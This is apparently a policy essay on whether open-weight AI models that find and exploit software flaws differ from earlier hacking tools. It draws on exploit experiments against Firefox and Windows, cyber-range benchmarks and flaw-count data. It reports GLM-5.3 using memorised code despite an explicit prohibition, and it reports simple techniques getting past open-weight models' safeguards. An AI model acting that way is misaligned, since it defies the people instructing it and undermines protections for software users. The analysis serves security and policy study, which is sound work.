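DARPA required the finalists to publish their code, a seemingly strong precedent for releasing autonomous hacking systems, but the release made little difference at first. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the competition's cloud service, which DARPA had shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Chin and colleagues, some of them from a university behind that system, rebuilt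 it to run locally and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

The teams also published only their own code. About 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. The most general part of each system, the language model, therefore stayed under the control of the company that developed it. Somebody could presumably connect one of these systems to an open-weight model today, but that part would then come from the open-weight release rather than the 2025 release.

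The table sets out these tools roughly in order of generality.

| Tool | What it targets | What makes it stop working | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | About a dozen known weaknesses in networked machines | Owners fix those weaknesses | The network to scan, and any break-in |
| Metasploit | Any flaw for which somebody has contributed an exploit | Patches end one exploit at a time; the toolkit fades if contributions stop | The target, the choice of exploit, and what to do once inside |
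| Mimikatz | The way Windows handles logins | Microsoft changes the design and organisations adopt the change | Access to a machine, and the choice of which logins to use |
| AFL | Almost any program that somebody can build a harness for | No single fix; it finds less over time in code that does not change | The harness, the judgement of which crashes matter, the exploit and the attack |
| 2016 competition systems | Programs written for the contest's simplified computer | Flaws of a type that the designers did not program in | The types of flaw to look for, and any target outside the contest |
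| 2025 competition systems | Open-source programs in C and Java | The cloud service closes or a model's developer withdraws access | The software to examine, a check of the patches, and any exploit or attack |

### From flaw-finding tools to AI models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use automated flaw-finding to argue against restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that defenders can run such tools on their own systems and fix what they find before anyone attacks. They conclude that advances in this area "tend to favor defenders over attackers", so limiting the spread of these abilities would be counterproductive. The policies they oppose include bans on open-weight models.

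This claim is narrower than it may appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Google, which added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software. That shows a rich and skilled defender benefiting, but it does not measure what attackers could do with the same tools. The claim also covers only finding flaws, not building exploits or carrying out attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor make it conditional on the balance between attack and defence staying as it is, and they list the release of an open-weight model among the sudden shocks that societies should prepare to absorb. Their essay supports a presumption in favour of openness, which evidence about attackers could overturn.

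Critics of the precedent reply that a fuzzer only produces files that crash a program. To do damage, somebody still has to work out which crashes matter, turn one into a reliable exploit, choose a victim, get in and decide what to take. This involves a lot of sorting. By Brumley's figures, Mayhem recorded about 190 crashes for every bug and about 55 bugs for every exploit. He also describes a hacker called Loki, who spent a long time studying how web browsers work before winning $145,000 at a 2016 contest for demonstrating new flaws in three of them. AFL speeds up the work of someone like Loki, but a beginner doesn't know how to turn its crash files into an attack.

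This is a good answer for AFL but not for the older tools taken together. Mayhem built its own exploits, Metasploit carries out break-ins and Mimikatz collects logins. By 2016 there was a tool for nearly every step of an attack. The attacker still had to connect them by reading the output of one tool, working out what it meant and deciding what to try next.

Connecting the steps is hard even for specialists. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams' 2025 scores to whether their systems kept running. They suspect that two of the strongest systems failed because one project filled about a terabyte of disk space. A person watching would have noticed and freed up space. None of the teams had tried using a language model for that kind of troubleshooting.

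Models have since become much better at this. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance. By April 2026, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and models have since carried out whole attacks with little supervision.

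Fussell thinks publishing attack techniques has usually been worth it, but he doubts this will last, because companies train models on public write-ups and the models then help people who could not have used the write-ups themselves. He expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, and already sees conference speakers describing a technique without releasing the code. This shift would make it harder for newcomers to learn, and companies that build their defences from public research would have to find private partners.

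Fussell sees it as a benefit that professionals like him would regain their lead over less committed rivals. But secrecy would help less if models can work out new techniques without reading about them. Either way, his doubt is a problem for anyone who relies on the precedent, because it suggests that AI is changing the results of the practice the precedent comes from.

Judging by the older tools, the second premise of the difference argument mostly describes a difference of degree. Free tools that stay useful after any given flaw is patched have existed for decades, and AFL has been finding unknown flaws since 2013. SATAN let anyone who could click a mouse use expert knowledge, and Mayhem built exploits without human help. Models do these things on more software and with less preparation. Their ability to recognise types of flaw that nobody programmed them to look for is closer to being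 new, since Brumley regarded it as the human advantage.

The clearest difference from earlier tools is that a single downloadable model, given instructions in plain language, can make the judgements people used to make when moving from one tool to the next. Critics' better argument is that a model reduces the human skill needed at every step after a flaw is found. This argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, adaptation and the replacement of skilled labour. An objection based only on a model's ability to keep finding flaws would also apply to AFL.

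## What open-weight models can find and exploit

The second premise of the difference argument is that a general model keeps finding new flaws after people have fixed the old ones. AFL already does that, but a model would differ from AFL if it could also turn those flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview can, but Anthropic controls who uses it. For open release, the relevant models are those that anyone can download, and in the second half of 2026 several groups tested how far these models get.

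### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who starts with a program's code has to get through up to four stages:

1. Finding a flaw means noticing code that looks wrong. The suspicion may be mistaken.
2. Proving the flaw means producing an input that makes the program fail because of it. Researchers call such an input a *proof of concept*.
3. Building an exploit means turning the failure into something an attacker wants, such as reading a file or running a command.
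4. Chaining means combining several exploits, because one is often not enough to get past all of a program's protections.

Web browsers show why chaining is necessary. A browser handles the content of each website in a *sandbox*, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process needs a second flaw to get out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a number of the Firefox flaws it describes were of this second kind. To look for them, the model could alter the sandboxed part of the browser, as if an attacker already controlled it. Fuzzers rarely find such flaws, so the discoveries were valuable to Mozilla, but attackers cannot use these flaws against Firefox users without first breaking into the sandboxed process.

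In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much harder the later stages are. They gave several closed Claude models, with their safeguards off, 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages and 21 for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The models had to find the flaw that each patch fixed, demonstrate it on the unpatched version, and then build an exploit. The table gives the results for the two strongest models.

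| Model | Firefox flaws proved (of 18) | Firefox exploits built | Windows flaws proved (of 21) | Windows exploits giving full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview proved only three more flaws than Opus 4.8 in each program, but it built four times as many Firefox exploits and was the only model to take full control of Windows. A test that stopped at the second stage would not have shown most of this difference. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing. The Firefox exploits were less complete because Xiao and colleagues tested only one part of the browser, on its own. An attacker targeting the whole browser would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

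### Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox

In the Firefox experiment of October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could get through all four stages against a complete browser. Mozilla describes the security fixes in Firefox's public code as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. Ament and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would recognise and use these fixes.

The researchers designed the test to simulate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. GLM-5.3 received one version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German technology site. The researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release and gave it no further help. It had to work out which changes concerned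 security, choose which flaws to use, and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. In one attempt, the model gained some control over the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections stopped it from reading the file. It worked out why its attempts were crashing, dropped the approaches that failed, and added further stages until the attack worked.

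Each successful attack took about $1,000 of computing, but Epoch's research on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, though perhaps much less than Epoch did. Once the setup exists, attacking another version costs about $1,000. That figure matters more for judging whether a model stays useful, because Mozilla now releases a new version about once a week.

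None of the companies that hosted the model for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, but nothing else distinguished their requests from a real attacker's.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on it. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. But the six-out-of-six success rate is specific to Firefox, and an attacker targeting Chrome users that month could not have relied on GLM-5.3.

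Epoch's experiment matters for the second premise because the model used Mozilla's fixes as the starting point for new exploits, whereas Microsoft's patch began to make EternalBlue less useful. Each new exploit would have worked only briefly, since the next update would remove the flaw it relied on, but the model could then use the next batch of fixes to develop another.

To exploit the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined what it had learned from Mozilla's published fixes with a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had made public. The fixes alone were not enough. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered the zero-day by itself in every attempt.

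The count of six successes is also less impressive because three of the six versions were minor updates to the other three, and the attacks on the latest versions all needed the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. When they published, it was not known whether GLM-5.3 could find another flaw to replace it. If it can, the second premise holds for Firefox, at least for now, but if not, Mozilla has made the model much less useful against Firefox with one patch. Repeating the experiment on later versions would directly test the premise.

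### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. It announced the model in August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment describing GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment twelve days later.

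In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the open-weight models' safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the tests and, as a competitor, benefits if customers or governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous. But CAISI has no model to sell, and Epoch encountered no refusals in its own experiment, so the main findings do not depend on trusting Anthropic.

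Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 (12%) and 56 for Mythos Preview (14%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. In that case, an attacker could download a model in late August that was about as good at building exploits as the one Anthropic had restricted to selected companies less than five months earlier.

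The comparison apparently used ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. Z.ai had published its own ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Since 12% and 54.4% can't both be the success rate under the same rules, the figures are useful only for comparing models within each set of results.

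Z.ai's results suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5, a model Anthropic released in June, in finding flaws but not in exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of detecting flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 was well ahead with 78.0%. In a third test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Companies usually publish results that make their products look good, so the two exploitation results, where Z.ai's model lost, are more believable than its CyberGym score.

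Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. These flaws are in real software, but finding them is an early step toward exploiting them, and the total does not measure how many an attacker could use.

A further problem with benchmarks for finding flaws is that models can draw on code they remember from training. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws it had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful attempts examined. Sometimes the memory gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited this. Irregular has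 seen closed models rely on memory too.

A model that remembers the original code can more easily find a planted flaw, because it can spot what changed. Memory would help much less with a real flaw, since the remembered code may contain the same mistake. Scores on tests with planted flaws therefore probably exaggerate how well a model would do on real software. Epoch's experiment largely avoids this problem because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the model could not have memorised fixes that Mozilla published in the following two months.

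Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. It refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, but failed the other ten on every attempt. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model. Closed models began making comparable progress with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

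### How far open models trail closed ones

The most careful public estimate of the lag comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed equally well.

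The first of two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little experience of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners, and eight suited experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The comparison is least reliable at the expert level, which had only eight tasks and covers the skills a serious attacker would need most.

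The second kind of test was the *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The range called "The Last Ones" represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

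AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It gave the short tasks more weight than the ranges because it had only a few ranges. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full run on the range, compared with $85 for either of the two Claude models.

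CAISI reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), rating the model's cyber abilities as comparable to those of Opus 4.6.

These estimates cover a period before open-weight models had to match the gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which were some of the biggest AISI had ever measured. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, has since done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither model completed the hardest range. In AISI's view, the lag has "broadly held" while the models that anyone can download have become more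 capable.

Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch's index, is at the longer end of AISI's range. Counted back from August, that lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. This is hard to reconcile with Blanco's figures, which show GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview at building exploits. The estimates probably differ because the lag depends on which cyber skills a test or index covers. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was no more than about two months behind at detecting flaws but further behind at exploiting them.

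| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Barry, index of cyber skills | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
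| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

It is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found it only 93 days behind the best closed models on general measures, compared with about five months on AISI's cyber ranges.

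A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open-weight model five months behind may therefore be unable to do something that the best closed models do consistently. But if the lag stays between four and seven months, a model that can break into such a network will be available to download in the first half of 2027.

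### Tests without defenders

AISI notes that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models lost no points for setting off alerts. A model that noisily tried hundreds of things would score as well as one that moved quietly, though it might last only a few minutes in a network where staff watch for intruders. The results therefore can't show how soon somebody would notice the model, or whether it could get back in after losing access.

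The range is also easier than a real network because the model starts with access to the network, and the experts who built the range planted a series of flaws that lead to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the OpenAI models' success there is better evidence of what they could do to a real company. But Zero Energy has no active defenders either.

Epoch's experiment left out different parts of an attack. Its web page worked on anyone who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit without being discovered. Xiao and colleagues point out that choosing targets, delivering an exploit and evading detection all take time and resources. An attacker working in the patch gap has only days to do this before the update arrives. A model might help with these tasks, but Epoch did not test that.

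How much these omissions matter depends on the victim. A large bank has staff watching its network around the clock, so a test without defenders is poor evidence of what a model could do there. Many smaller organisations have nobody watching. AISI describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended company network, and the lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for real companies of that kind.

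## Whether software runs out of flaws to find

Epoch's experiment left open whether GLM-5.3 could find another flaw to replace the one that Mozilla fixed in October. Supporters of open release can argue that the model would eventually fail, because a given model can find only so many flaws in a given program. If the program's maker runs the same model first and fixes everything it finds, attackers can no longer use that model against the program, just as they can't use EternalBlue against a patched machine. Whether this can happen depends on how many flaws software contains, which security researchers were debating long before AI models could find any.

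### Sparse or dense

Dan Geer, a security specialist, asked in a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the problem if a program has six, but makes no noticeable difference if it has six thousand. Geer bet that flaws are sparse. He proposed that the American government outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and make them all public, so that the supply would run down.

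Eric Rescorla had been more pessimistic in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He used public records of flaws in several operating systems to check whether discoveries became rarer as a product aged, as they should if researchers were using up the supply, but could not find a clear decline. If he was right, publishing a flaw gives users the work of patching and endangers those who don't patch, without making the next flaw any harder to find.

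By contrast, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in *Milk or Wine* (2006) that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's original code did become rarer, but slowly. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose programmers make security a priority. They studied seven and a half years of it and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it, so they could separate flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions. The median lifetime of flaws in the original code was at least 2.6 years.

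Bruce Schneier wrote in 2014 that software flaws seemed plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two groups found it within days of each other. The easy flaws in a program might therefore run out while most of the hard ones remain.

How easy a flaw is to find depends on who or what is looking. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which dates from about the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. By every measure available, people had been making flaws in that code scarcer for decades, yet a new kind of search still found one.

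Advocates of openness make two arguments that rely on opposite assumptions about how common flaws are. The argument that publishing an exploit adds little, because attackers have plenty of other flaws to use, is strongest if flaws are dense. They also argue that defenders can fix everything a model is able to find, which is most plausible if flaws are sparse. Someone can consistently hold both views by arguing that flaws were dense for human researchers but that AI makes searching efficient enough to exhaust them. This is a prediction about AI that the record of published exploits cannot confirm.

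### A model of two searchers

Attackers and defenders can both use a better tool for finding flaws, so its effect depends on how many flaws attackers find that defenders have missed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), as Murphy and Stone summarise it, finds that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. When investment is low, defenders have probably not found the particular flaw that an attacker comes across. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough can plausibly find all of them.

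A small model shows how this works. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability p, and defenders find it with the same probability, independently of the attackers. A flaw is *exposed* if attackers find it and defenders do not, which has probability p × (1 − p). The expected number of exposed flaws is

E = N × p × (1 − p)

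With 100 flaws, this gives 9 exposed flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9. Better tools increase the number of exposed flaws until p reaches 0.5, because attackers find more flaws while defenders still miss most of them. Beyond that point, further improvement reduces the number.

This version assumes that every machine gets every patch. Now suppose that a share u of machines does not have the patches. On those machines, attackers can also use the flaws that defenders found. The average number of usable flaws per machine becomes

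E = N × p × (1 − p × (1 − u))

The table gives the results for 100 flaws. Based on Qualys's latest figures, the 30% column roughly corresponds to an attacker who strikes four weeks after CISA lists a flaw, and the 70% column to one who strikes after one week.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Everyone patches (u = 0) | 30% unpatched (u = 0.3) | 70% unpatched (u = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
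| 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 | 66 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

With 30% of machines unpatched, exposure peaks at about 36 flaws, when p is about 0.71. Even if defenders find every flaw, it falls only to 30 usable flaws on the average machine. When half the machines or more are unpatched, every improvement in searching increases exposure. The defensive advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict at high levels of investment therefore depends on patches reaching machines quickly, as well as on how well defenders search.

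The unpatched share matters more now that models can build exploits from published flaws. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a closed OpenAI model, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. Such a model could endanger people running an outdated version of a program even if it found no new flaws in that program.

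Counting exposed flaws also makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one. With 100 flaws and perfect patching, each side would have to find more than 99% of them before the attacker had less than an even chance of holding at least one that defenders had missed. But a program with several layers of protection forces an attacker to find a usable flaw in each layer. Lohn (2025) lists both points in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, among nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage. He concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer, and a formula with three variables does not provide one.

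The two sides also rarely search equally well. If attackers find half of the 100 flaws, 5 are exposed when the maker finds 90% and 50 when the maker never searches. Murphy and Stone stress that the favourable result applies only to organisations that invest in defence, and that many do not.

### Shared models, new code and stronger models

The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, but they may be running the same AI model. In that case they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose both sides get the same result for a share s of the flaws and search independently for the rest. The number of exposed flaws then falls to N × p × (1 − p) × (1 − s). With 100 flaws, p at 0.5 and s at 0.8, attackers have 5 flaws to use instead of 25. Defenders benefit only if they search and patch before attackers strike.

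The flaws found seem to overlap heavily between runs of one model and less between different models. In Epoch's experiment, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt, although Mozilla had been searching the browser with other companies' models for months. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome team designed its search system to work with both open-weight and closed models to use the strengths of each. A software maker that wants to find every flaw GLM-5.3 can find should therefore run GLM-5.3, even if a better model is available. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, which is an advantage of openness here.

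Strong and weak models also appear to find some of the same flaws. The security company Aisle used smaller, cheaper public models to replicate many of the findings that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview, according to Schneier on Security. But checking a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so this probably overstates how many the smaller models would have found by themselves.

New code changes the result more fundamentally, because N is no longer fixed. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, each round of searching finds and fixes half of those present, and a new release then adds 20. Successive rounds would find 500, 260, 140, 80 and 50 flaws, with the count falling towards the 20 that each release adds. A steady stream of finds is therefore not evidence that the old code has an endless supply of flaws, because searchers may have found nearly all of those and now be finding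 mostly new ones.

AI could increase or reduce the number of new flaws. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", and they note that even bug fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the companies 1Password and Veracode have shown the same problem in AI-written fixes. But AI could also catch flaws before release, when they can't yet endanger users. Mozilla planned in May to have models check each change to Firefox as it enters the code.

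Developers can also remove many flaws at once by changing a program's design. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, all of which relied on altering certain shared objects in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each flaw separately, and its logs later recorded many unsuccessful attempts by AI models to use the same approach. Unlike an ordinary patch, a change like this also protects code written later.

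Stronger models have the opposite effect, because they can find flaws that earlier models missed. A model that searches the same code repeatedly will eventually find few new flaws, and those that remain will be the ones it is bad at finding. If this is right, the rate of discovery should spike after each major improvement in models and then decline.

Which model has run out of flaws to find matters to the argument about open release. A model downloaded in August does not improve when a better one appears in November, so defenders who use the November model could fix most of the flaws the August model can find. Users can still improve the August model somewhat by training it further or building better tools around it. Mozilla credits its own success both to more capable models and to better methods of directing them, running many at once and filtering their output.

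### Counts from Firefox, Chrome and Project Glasswing

Firefox has one of the clearest public records. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in each month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April bugs, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. Some of the bugs that Mozilla described were 15 or 20 years old, so two decades of searching had not found every flaw even in the old code. Older methods also still worked. About 37 of April's fixes came from fuzzing and other techniques that did not use the new system, more than Mozilla had made by all methods in a typical month of 2025.

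The spring figures also show that a stronger model can find more flaws in code that a weaker one has already searched. In a two-week search early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports for Mozilla, and 22 of the bugs it found were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla released fixes in Firefox 148, according to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Two versions later, Mythos Preview's total was twelve times as high. Part of the increase came from Mozilla's own search system, which it had built in the meantime and run on many machines at once.

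Mozilla argued that zero-days in well-structured software will eventually run out because defenders will find them first, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But in May its engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and OpenAI's announcement in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser suggests that they still haven't. These might be old flaws that other models had missed or recent mistakes, and only the old ones would count against Mozilla's prediction.

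Official counts seem to point to a decline once they are adjusted for a change in how Mozilla lists bugs. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in October's Firefox 159. Firefox 150, the April version with the 271 fixes, had only 41 entries in its official list, but three of them were bundles that together contained 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since stopped bundling. If Mozilla had listed each bug separately in April, Firefox 150 would have had about 354 entries, so Firefox 159 had a little under half as many.

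Even the adjusted figures don't establish that flaws are running out. Mozilla moved to a faster release schedule in September, so Firefox 159 had less time to accumulate fixes, and the number of fixes per week may not have fallen. The Firefox team also now devotes 27% of its engineering effort to fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year ago, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

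Chrome's figures have the same weakness. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw that its AI system found this year had been in the code for more than 13 years. CESNET's November bulletin, *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists 204 fixes in Chrome. That is well below the summer's average of 536 per version, but the 204 fixes come from a single update, and Google may have released several updates in the time that one version used to take.

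Counts from companies with many products are even weaker evidence of whether a program is running out of flaws. The CESNET bulletin also lists 318 fixes from Atlassian, spread over several programs for managing software projects. Microsoft's monthly patch totals likewise combine Windows, Office and many other products. The total could reach a record because Microsoft has started to search a product it had neglected, or be low because its engineers are behind with the fixes.

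The largest numbers come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Hacker News reports that participants found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical. Anthropic considers the totals an undercount because they come from a survey of only some participants, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times as great.

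Such totals show that software contained far more findable flaws than human researchers had been reporting. They cannot show whether the supply is shrinking, because the search kept expanding. The project began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A new partner scanning its software for the first time would add thousands of flaws to the total even if the original partners had stopped finding any. Outsiders cannot separate the new partners' findings from those of the original partners. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for keeping the details to itself and calls something about the data "fishy."

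Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source software, so outsiders can track them over time. In May Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected flaws. The ledger had 26,153 in September and 37,966 in early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier VulnCheck count. If the three figures measure the same thing, discovery has sped up. But the ledger also includes finds by other Claude models, and not all of its entries are confirmed flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program.

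Even after a flaw is found, attackers can use it until somebody fixes it. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings, or 0.6%, that the ledger marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) disputes parts of VulnCheck's reading and points out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. For the open-source projects in the ledger, though, finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. An attacker with a comparable model could presumably find many of the same flaws today.

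### How to tell whether flaws are running out

None of these series shows a decline in the number of flaws found in code that a model has already searched. This is only weak evidence that software isn't running out of flaws to find, because none of the series could show such a decline clearly. Each one combines results from old and new code, from successive models, or from periods when the number of searchers was growing and periods when it was fixed.

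Mozilla knows when each faulty line entered Firefox, so it could use Ozment and Schechter's method and publish the number of flaws AI finds by the age of the code. If that number fell for code from before 2026 but held steady for newer code, defenders would be using up the flaws in the older code. A stricter test would also keep the model the same. Somebody could run GLM-5.3 on one version of a program, fix every flaw it found, and run it again with the same budget. If a second or third run found almost nothing, the model would be close to useless for finding new flaws in that version.

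Another approach estimates the number of flaws from the overlap between searches, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many of a later catch are marked. If one search finds 50 flaws, an independent search finds 40, and 20 are in both sets, the program probably has about 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100 flaws that searches of this kind can find. A small overlap suggests that many flaws remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches favour the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use similar models.

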